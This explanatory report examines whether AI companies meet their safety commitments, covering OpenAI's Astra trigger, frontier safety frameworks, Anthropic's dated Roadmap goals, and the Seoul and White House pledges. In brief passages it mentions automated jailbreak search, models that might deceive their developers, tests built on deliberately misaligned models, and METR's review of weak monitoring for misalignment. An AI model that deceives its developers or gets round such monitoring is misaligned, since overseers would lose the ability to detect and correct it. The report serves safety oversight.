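The case is good evidence that a company will sometimes declare a trigger even when doing so sets back its own work. OpenAI did not wait for proof, and it told the public the day after it reached its conclusion. Besides the delay, OpenAI took on new monitoring with an overhead of about 20 percent of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

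But OpenAI had to work out what Critical safeguards should be after it needed them. It then judged for itself, 25 days after the first announcement, that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and outsiders had no standard from before August to compare them with. It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt, because some work on Astra continued under new controls that OpenAI could say were the missing safeguards.

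A company can also reorganize the staff who assess its models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement by cutting the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Because the threshold requires months of evidence, a company that waited for it would respond several months after the acceleration began. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent with superhuman abilities.

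OpenAI schedules its recurring safety reviews in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It also reassesses the framework at least once a year and publishes important changes within 30 days. OpenAI considers an update to a model's report unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At one release every ten weeks, that exception would apply about 40 percent of the time, and a planned release can be delayed.

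### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of Tracked Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, the company must assess the risk and take proportionate measures before the model becomes more dangerous, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

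In the previous version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, assessments started with a model's first external release or a meaningful jump in capability, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. An internal governance body decides whether a model is ready for broad release and has to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

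Early levels help because a company may need months to build a safeguard. With Astra, OpenAI had only a few days between the first worrying test results and the Critical warning. But early levels don't help if a model jumps past several of them, or if the company responds to a warning only with more tests. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests.

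Meta and xAI, whose frameworks also appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, took different approaches in 2025. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. Meta's own leaders made the decision after testing. The word "uniquely" weakens this condition, because Meta's model might not meet it if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

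xAI used test scores for some risks. In its August 2025 framework, one condition for deploying a model was that it lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The planned deployment starts the clock and xAI runs the test, but outsiders can repeat a public test once they have access to the model. That makes the threshold unusually easy to check. It is also very lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

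### Dates against triggers

Dates are easy for outsiders to check, and they make a company start work before it urgently needs the result. An early start matters for security, for example, because a company can't build strong protection against spies in the few days after a worrying test result. Anthropic hopes that its Roadmap will act as a "forcing function" for safety work that can conflict with its commercial priorities. However, a company that sets a date has to guess when it will need the safeguard, and if the model is ready sooner, the safeguard can be too late even if the company meets its deadline.

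A company can use a trigger, which makes safety work due when a model reaches a set threshold, so that it doesn't have to guess how fast its models will improve. If progress is slow, the company can wait, but if there is a sudden breakthrough, it has to act immediately. The main weakness of triggers is that the company usually decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and it may benefit from deciding that the model hasn't.

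The stricter the response an if-then commitment requires, the more a company gains by denying that the condition has been met. GovAI reports that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI adds that the incentive could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

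A similar problem came up in February 2026. Anthropic's old policy required a detailed argument about misalignment risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling it out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and that promise did not depend on a model reaching the entry-level researcher threshold.

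Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the entry-level threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition of that threshold in April and again in July. Since the July change, the threshold does not count as crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress of this kind might simply continue without speeding up.

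That argument is reasonable, but the timing is still a problem. Anthropic was redefining the threshold while its models were close to it, and outsiders can't easily tell a better definition from a more convenient one. A company could reduce the suspicion by applying each new definition only to models it hasn't started training.

Anthropic has less incentive to avoid declaring the threshold crossed than it did under the old policy, because it has dropped its commitment to pause. It still has some incentive, because the declaration could trigger a compulsory outside review and the promises that depend on competitors.

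OpenAI's announcement about Astra is evidence against the most cynical view of triggers. However, the warning only delayed the model by weeks. Announcing that a model has exceptional hacking skills also tells customers how capable it is. A company might be less forthcoming about a model that seemed to be deceiving its developers.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly corrects the idea that the earlier triggers could force the company to stop.

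Some triggers for safety work don't require anyone to measure a capability. A company knows when it starts a training run, and the public can see when it releases a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts that rule, it will have to produce the documents even if it believes the model is harmless, though the documents could still be poor.

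Most safety work should probably be due at a visible event, an early warning or a fixed date, whichever comes first. The company would then have to do the work by the date even if it never declared that the event or warning had occurred. Requiring it to act when it can't rule out a dangerous capability would further reduce its incentive to delay, because it could no longer use uncertainty as a reason to wait. The main drawback is unnecessary work when a date arrives and little has changed.

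### Making a milestone checkable

A company could keep a promise to "invest in cybersecurity" by buying one software license. In the table, that promise becomes a goal to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

| Part | What can go wrong without it | Wording that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | Almost any spending counts | "No employee will be able to copy the weights of an unreleased model without a second employee's approval." |
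| Date | The work can stay unfinished forever | "This will apply to every system that stores such weights by March 31, 2027." |
| Owner | No one has to answer for a delay | "Our chief information security officer is responsible." |
| Test of completion | The company decides what "finished" means | "An independent security firm will choose systems from our full inventory and make 50 attempts to copy weights with one employee's access. All 50 must fail by the deadline." |
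| Public status | Outsiders hear about problems only at the end | "We will publish our progress on the first of each month, and the firm's result within a week of receiving it." |
| Rule for revision | The company can move the date the day before | "We may change this goal until February 28 if we publish the old text, the new text and our reasons. Any later change counts as a miss." |
| Consequence | The company can ignore a miss | "If we miss the date, we will not start pretraining another frontier model until we pass the test." |

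An outsider could now judge whether the company kept its promise without knowing much about computer security. If the firm reports on March 20 that all 50 attempts failed, the company has met the goal. If one attempt succeeds and the company doesn't fix the problem and pass a new test by March 31, it has missed the goal, however much it spent. A decision on February 15 to move the deadline to June counts as a revision, but the same decision on March 10 counts as a miss.

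A promise to spend $50 million would also be checkable, but it wouldn't show whether the model was better protected. The better version covers only one way to steal a model. Two employees could still work together, or a hacker could find a flaw in the approval software. The company also shouldn't publish a list of every system that stores its weights, since the list would help thieves, so the security firm checks the full inventory and only the result is made public.

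The consequence for missing a goal is the hardest part to make believable, because the company would have to enforce it against itself. Anthropic's policy requires it to discuss any missed Roadmap goals in its Risk Reports, so the main penalty is damage to its reputation. A contract or a law could impose a heavier penalty, but that would also give the company a reason to choose easier goals.

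## What became of Anthropic's published list of dated safety goals?

Anthropic's first Frontier Safety Roadmap, from February 2026, had eight goals with target dates between April 2026 and July 2027. By early December, Anthropic had marked four as complete and retired one, and the other three were not yet due. Anthropic published the Roadmap with version 3.0 of its safety policy, in which it dropped its implied promise to pause.

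### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The old promise always had an exception. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. But Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, according to GovAI, and many readers thought the promise was binding.

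Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defends the change by arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped to build safeguards while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if that company had not stopped. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

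The strength of this argument depends on how long a pause would last. A company can pause briefly without losing its position, as OpenAI's delay with Astra showed, but it could fall much further behind if it had to wait until someone invented the necessary safeguards. When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it gave the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as an example of a safeguard that no company can build alone. RAND, a research organization, has described that level of security as "currently not possible".

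Anthropic also had trouble telling whether its models had crossed the old thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade rivals and governments to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action, and governments had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.

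Under its old policy, Anthropic treated certain safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a requirement for launching its models. It credits that requirement with making its staff develop better filters for dangerous content, and it hopes the Roadmap will create similar pressure. However, the Roadmap's goals are nonbinding, so a late goal would not delay a launch the way a missing safeguard could under the old policy.

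### GovAI's cautious approval

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI, describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. They also thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. They did not expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but deployed the model anyway.

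They also criticized what Anthropic offered in exchange. They argued that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the Roadmap's goals. Anthropic also sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

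They came to a more positive view by comparing Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its plans and risks, which they thought was better than keeping a promise it would not follow in practice. They also pointed out that the old policy named higher levels of protection without defining them, while the Roadmap has concrete near-term goals.

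Others were less satisfied. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, was still criticizing the loss of the old commitments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which safeguards future models will need, but it also makes a promise less valuable to anyone relying on it.

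GovAI's approval depended on how Anthropic carried out the changes, and the Roadmap now has almost ten months of evidence about that.

### What happened to each goal

Anthropic logs changes on the Roadmap itself and keeps the earlier wording of its goals in an archive. The table combines both sources and splits some goals into separate deadlines.

| Goal | Original date | Later date | Status on December 5, 2026 |
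|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Started two, logged on April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished on March 29 |
| Set a new goal on data retention or announce that there would be none | May 11, 2026 | None | Announced on May 5 that there would be none |
| Finish the first phase of a project on extreme security | May 15, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" achieved, logged on October 19 |
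| Build a prototype to verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None | Achieved, logged on October 19 |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | None | Logged as complete on July 8 |
| Make checks on Claude's alignment more systematic | October 1, 2026 | None | Retired on October 19, partly unfinished |
| Find ways around safeguards better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | None | Finished on October 6, 2026 |
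| Publish a proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | None | Pending |
| Automate investigations of attacks that use Claude | January 1, 2027 | None | Pending |
| Keep and analyze central records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Pending |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | None | Pending |
| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | None | Pending |

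Two log entries are too imprecise to show whether Anthropic was on time. It wrote that it had started the security projects "by April 2nd", a day after the deadline, and completed the policy goal "by July 8th", a week after. It may have done either earlier. Anthropic decided that its Advanced AI Framework satisfied the policy goal, but didn't publish new policy goals until October 19.

#### The security projects

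One of the two projects tested what Anthropic's research would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. The first phase required only an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic postponed the deadline for this phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on the broader list of security improvements due in July 2027. It also said it was skeptical, after early discussions, that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

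On October 19, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory and built prototypes to test how much the extra security would slow its work, but it had not focused on the physical controls. Anthropic probably completed the first phase as defined, but it did not carry out everything in the description of the wider project. The archive lists the status only as "Completed September 30, 2026".

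The delay was reasonable if the broader improvements were more urgent, and the staff at least moved to another safety goal instead of a product launch. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is unable to finish a project or has chosen to put its staff elsewhere.

The second project aimed to confirm that an output came from a particular set of model weights, so that Anthropic could detect secret changes to a model. The company says its prototype works on the systems that run its models in production. To build it, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all the text its models produce or process internally. The signing has already exposed one harmless fault.

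#### Data retention and the case for having no date

Anthropic lets many customers use its models without the company storing their data, which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. The original goal was to analyze this problem and then set new Roadmap goals, although the detailed wording also allowed Anthropic to announce that it would not set any. Anthropic finished its internal report three days early and announced that it would set no new goals. This met the wording of the original goal but did not give the public another date to check.

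Anthropic said it was already starting a major project to improve data retention for some future models. It argued that a separate dated goal would not help because other internal processes would put enough pressure on the staff. This is plausible, since a public deadline may add only paperwork if a team already has to finish something before a launch.

But Anthropic said the Roadmap was meant both to coordinate its own staff and to show customers, policymakers and other developers where safety work was going. The argument about internal pressure applies only to the first purpose. Anthropic promised to publish its thinking on data retention but set no deadline, so outsiders could no longer tell whether the project was late.

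#### Automated red-teaming

Anthropic's clearest success was a system that searches for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company set this goal with only "moderate confidence" but finished almost three months early.

Anthropic compared the automated system with bug bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, which rewarded outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The test used eight questions on each of three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, for 24 combinations. The system matched the best human submission in one combination and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

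This is strong evidence that the system is useful, because Anthropic chose the bug bounties as the comparison when it set the goal. But the 24 results are not independent, since the same eight questions appear three times. The goal also covered chemical weapons, while Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. It did not explain in the log how it scored the submissions, though it planned to publish more detail. Finding jailbreaks faster protects the public only if Anthropic then fixes them, and the goal did not include fixing them.

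#### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic says it completed most parts of its alignment goal. By its account, it kept Claude's constitution public and up to date and assessed its models against that constitution. It also used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, more in those assessments.

Anthropic fell short on red-teaming its own arguments that Claude was aligned. One way to do this is to deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether the company's tests catch it. Anthropic did some of this work, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had been more confident about this part than about interpretability, which it says it delivered.

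Anthropic also checked a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Stopping may be a sensible use of staff time, but the original plan was to look for serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so the lack of new findings may partly reflect the limits of what Claude can notice.

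Anthropic had not completed the red-teaming by October 1 and gave no public notice until October 19, so this part of the goal counts as both missed and abandoned. The company says it is reconsidering which goals are most effective for alignment and will publish its thinking, but again it gives no date. The only alignment promise that remains in effect for now is the 90-day limit for updating the public constitution.

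Version 3.0 of the policy makes the missed work, systematic alignment assessments with adversarial red-teaming, part of Anthropic's own plan for when AI dramatically accelerates research. According to the Roadmap, that could happen as early as the start of 2027. Anthropic expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, and its list of expected accomplishments still includes "systematic alignment audits".

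### The goals still pending

Neither of the new policy goals had fallen due by December 5, 2026, and on November 24 the Roadmap still listed both as pending. Anthropic has started the work that the December proposal will draw on. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them, all of which the proposal has to address.

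Anthropic could also meet the January policy goal by explaining why it decided against a proposal, which makes the goal easier to meet. Readers will at least learn what the company decided.

The two technical goals due on January 1 will be harder to check. One is a system that can investigate misuse of Claude with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products. The other is what Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which AI searches comprehensive records of the company's critical development work for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. That goal's title begins with "Moving toward", so Anthropic could claim some success almost regardless of what it has built.

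The security goal due in July 2027 has a similar problem. On October 19, Anthropic made the goal more ambitious by adding the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms to the list of improvements, without moving the deadline. But Anthropic could complete a "strong majority" of the items and still leave out the hardest ones, and it says that security depends on the weakest link. The July deadline could also come months after the dramatic acceleration that Anthropic thinks is plausible by early 2027.

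### How far to trust the log

The log is detailed, and Anthropic uses it to admit shortcomings such as the neglected physical controls and the incomplete red-teaming. Anthropic also logged that, from May until July 29, the Roadmap mistakenly gave September 15 instead of September 30 as the deadline for the first phase of the security project. The goals published on May 5 show the wrong date, although the log entry from the same day has the right one. The archive's version of the May goal shows only the corrected date, so independent copies of the page are still useful.

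Anthropic could update the log faster. Five of the twelve entries are from October 19, when the company reported on goals due on September 30 and October 1, and on the red-teaming system it had finished on October 6. For almost three weeks, Anthropic had not officially told the public whether it had met its autumn deadlines. The policy requires the company to provide updates but sets no deadline for those on the Roadmap.

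The log is much better evidence of what Anthropic decided than of how well it did the work. Anyone can confirm that the first phase moved to September, but an outsider would need access to Anthropic's private documents and systems to confirm that the data retention report was thorough or that the verification prototype works. Most of the early goals produced reports, proposals or prototypes. The goals that would most change Anthropic's daily operations are still pending, and its record so far is a poor guide to whether it will meet them.

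### What outside reviewers can check

The August Risk Report came out too early to cover the retired alignment goal, so the next report, due by February 2027, will have to cover it. METR's reviews of these reports give some idea of how much an outside reader can add.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that case on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim rests partly on the alignment assessments that the retired goal covered.

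The METR reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

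However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but could not inspect its systems to check the facts. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after feedback and kept its conclusions. Even so, a company with a veto could block a more damaging review.

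There is good evidence that METR does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, METR found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The terms for outside review have also improved. For its November review, METR had extensive private data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on what was redacted.

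METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk, which is different from auditing its Roadmap. To audit the red-teaming goal, for example, a reviewer would need the human and automated submissions and the rules for scoring them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. With this access, a reviewer might be able to check a goal before Anthropic declares it complete, if checking the Roadmap becomes part of the job.

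### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

In March 2026, GovAI hoped that other companies would publish Roadmaps too. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds and regular reviews, so they have no similar list of dated goals to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic's visible delays are weak evidence that it is less reliable than its rivals, because a company can't publicly miss a deadline it never published. Penalizing Anthropic for these delays would give other companies a reason to keep their dates private.

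## Have other promises by AI companies been kept on time?

Besides Anthropic's Roadmap, AI companies have made many individual promises with deadlines. They met some deadlines and missed others, and a few promises are worded too loosely to judge. The deadline that applied to the most companies came from the Seoul summit in May 2024.

### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, so they had almost nine months. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline.

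In March 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks among the 20 signatories:

| Status in March 2025 | First 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft published | xAI | None |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

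Nine of the first sixteen therefore published a finished document by the deadline. Several did so at the last minute, including Meta on February 3 and Amazon as the summit began.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, lists the group's results in more detail, with six companies complying fully, four partly, and six falling short. The Midas Project's test was stricter than METR's because a company could publish on time and still fail by leaving out something the Seoul text requires, such as examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk.

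Very little changed after the deadline. In December 2025, METR still counted twelve frameworks from the same twelve companies, although xAI had replaced its draft. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without a framework, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework by June 3, 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. As far as these lists show, companies that did not publish around the time of the summit have not published at all.

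Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give EU regulators a framework. But Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

Whether a company met the deadline also reveals little about what it committed to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best practice from every company would have scored 51 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI risk management is young compared with those industries, and they scored what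 companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do. They also found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

The Seoul signatories also promised to hold back any model that was too risky. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can argue that it has not broken its word. But outsiders who relied on the 2024 version now have a weaker promise, and there was never a deadline they could say the companies had missed.

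### The White House commitments

The commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023 have no deadline. The companies undertook them "immediately" and intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues took effect. A researcher can check whether a company had kept them by a given date, but not whether it kept them on time.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most thorough check. The results below come from the conference proceedings version, published in October 2025. It covers 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had itself published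 enough evidence by December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed less than six months earlier. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent.

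The overall average is just over half, but Wang and colleagues report different exact figures. The average is 54 percent in the abstract of the proceedings version, 53.3 percent in that version's results, and 52 percent in the abstracts of the preprint and the conference web page. The individual company scores they list add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5 percent. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

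The differences are larger for the security of model weights, on which companies scored worst. The average is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results section. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points. If Google and Amazon, the only others to score, earned one point each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17 percent.

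Companies did best on watermarking and other ways to show where AI-generated content comes from, averaging 92 percent. But Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 percent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe in detail how they protect their weights. The 17 percent is therefore a better measure of disclosure about security than of security itself. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect. The researchers also could not tell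 whether companies would have done the same things without signing.

### Why undated promises are hard to call late

Outsiders can't tell whether a promise is late unless they know when it was due. Meta's current safety framework commits it to publishing a model spec, a description of how it intends each of its frontier models to behave. The Future of Life Institute had found no detailed spec as of June 3, 2026. Meta had set no deadline, so it could publish one in 2028 and still claim to have kept its promise.

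A promise to do something "regularly" is also hard to check. In May 2025, an unauthorized change to the instructions behind xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it to make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing those instructions, known as system prompts, and promised to update them regularly. As of June 3, 2026, xAI had last updated the published prompts in December 2025. If it changed Grok's prompts after that, it broke its promise, but only xAI knows whether it did.

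Anthropic made a similar promise that is easier to check. It said it would log changes to the system prompts in its own apps, and the Future of Life Institute found entries for 13 models, up to Claude Opus 4.7. People can compare the log with the models on sale to see whether any are missing. However, the programmer Simon Willison found that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools a model can use.

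Sometimes a company reports that it has kept a promise without giving anyone a way to check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and security flaws. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had done so, but it did not say which companies had shared what.

### Late model documentation

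Undated promises about model documentation are easier to judge, because a report on a model's risks is most useful when people start to use the model. The Seoul signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and opened it to free users within days. It published a model card, its name for a short system card, 22 days after the release, on April 16. Google had told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. The model became generally available on June 17, so Google published the card two months before its own deadline. But Google could choose when to call the model generally available, and a very large number of people could already use it before then.

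Critics also said the first model card lacked detail. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The politicians had a good case that the delay defeated the purpose of the promise, but a weaker one that Google had missed a deadline.

Other companies have been slow too. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, and published its system card 23 days later. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and its model card is dated August 20, six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. If a company releases a new model every ten weeks and takes six weeks to publish each card, its newest model has no card more than half the time.

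### OpenAI's promises

#### Computing power for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

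This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not carry out the plan as people understood it in 2023. It is less clear whether OpenAI missed a deadline, because the four years end in July 2027 and the company could count safety research by other teams toward the total. It also never published how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders cannot calculate the 20 percent.

The pledge becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's computing capacity every year, because it refers to a fixed amount from 2023. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's capacity had grown about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 capacity, it would have been about 2 percent of capacity in 2025. OpenAI could probably still meet it, but that would not make up for what the team lacked in its first year.

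#### Media Manager

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and writers identify their work and keep it out of AI training. OpenAI aimed to have it in place "by 2025" but missed that goal. TechCrunch reported on January 1, 2025, that the tool had not appeared and that OpenAI had given no new date. The tool was hard to build because there can be thousands of copies of the same picture online, but OpenAI knew that when it chose the date.

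#### The 90-day review

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices. The committee would then report to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish an update. The 90 days ended on August 26, and OpenAI published the update on September 16.

The update was not late, because only the internal review had a deadline. OpenAI presumably finished that review on time, but the public could not confirm it. A company that wants credit for meeting deadlines would do better to set them for work the public can see.

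#### Teenagers and users in distress

On September 2, 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company announced a 120-day plan to improve how ChatGPT responds to teenagers and people in crisis. The period ended on December 31. OpenAI said it would launch as many of the improvements as possible in that time, so it could hardly fail to fulfill the plan as a whole.

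OpenAI set a separate deadline of one month for parental controls and launched them on September 29, after 27 days. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. These were the main features OpenAI had described, so it kept this promise. It also formed a council of outside experts on well-being in October.

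OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that the company would roll out a related measure, age-gating, "more fully" in December. OpenAI began the wider rollout of its age prediction system, which estimates whether a user is under 18, on January 20, 2026. If this is the system Altman meant, it was about three weeks late.

### xAI's deadline for itself

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 came with a promise to publish an updated version within three months. The Midas Project took that to mean May 10. The date passed without any public explanation from xAI, and the final version came out on August 20, which was 102 days late. By the stricter reading of the Seoul commitment, under which a draft doesn't count, it was more than six months late.

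The delay mattered because the draft was tentative. In the passage METR quotes, xAI described procedures that "could be used" to make its models safer. The final version is hardly firmer, describing procedures that xAI "may utilize".

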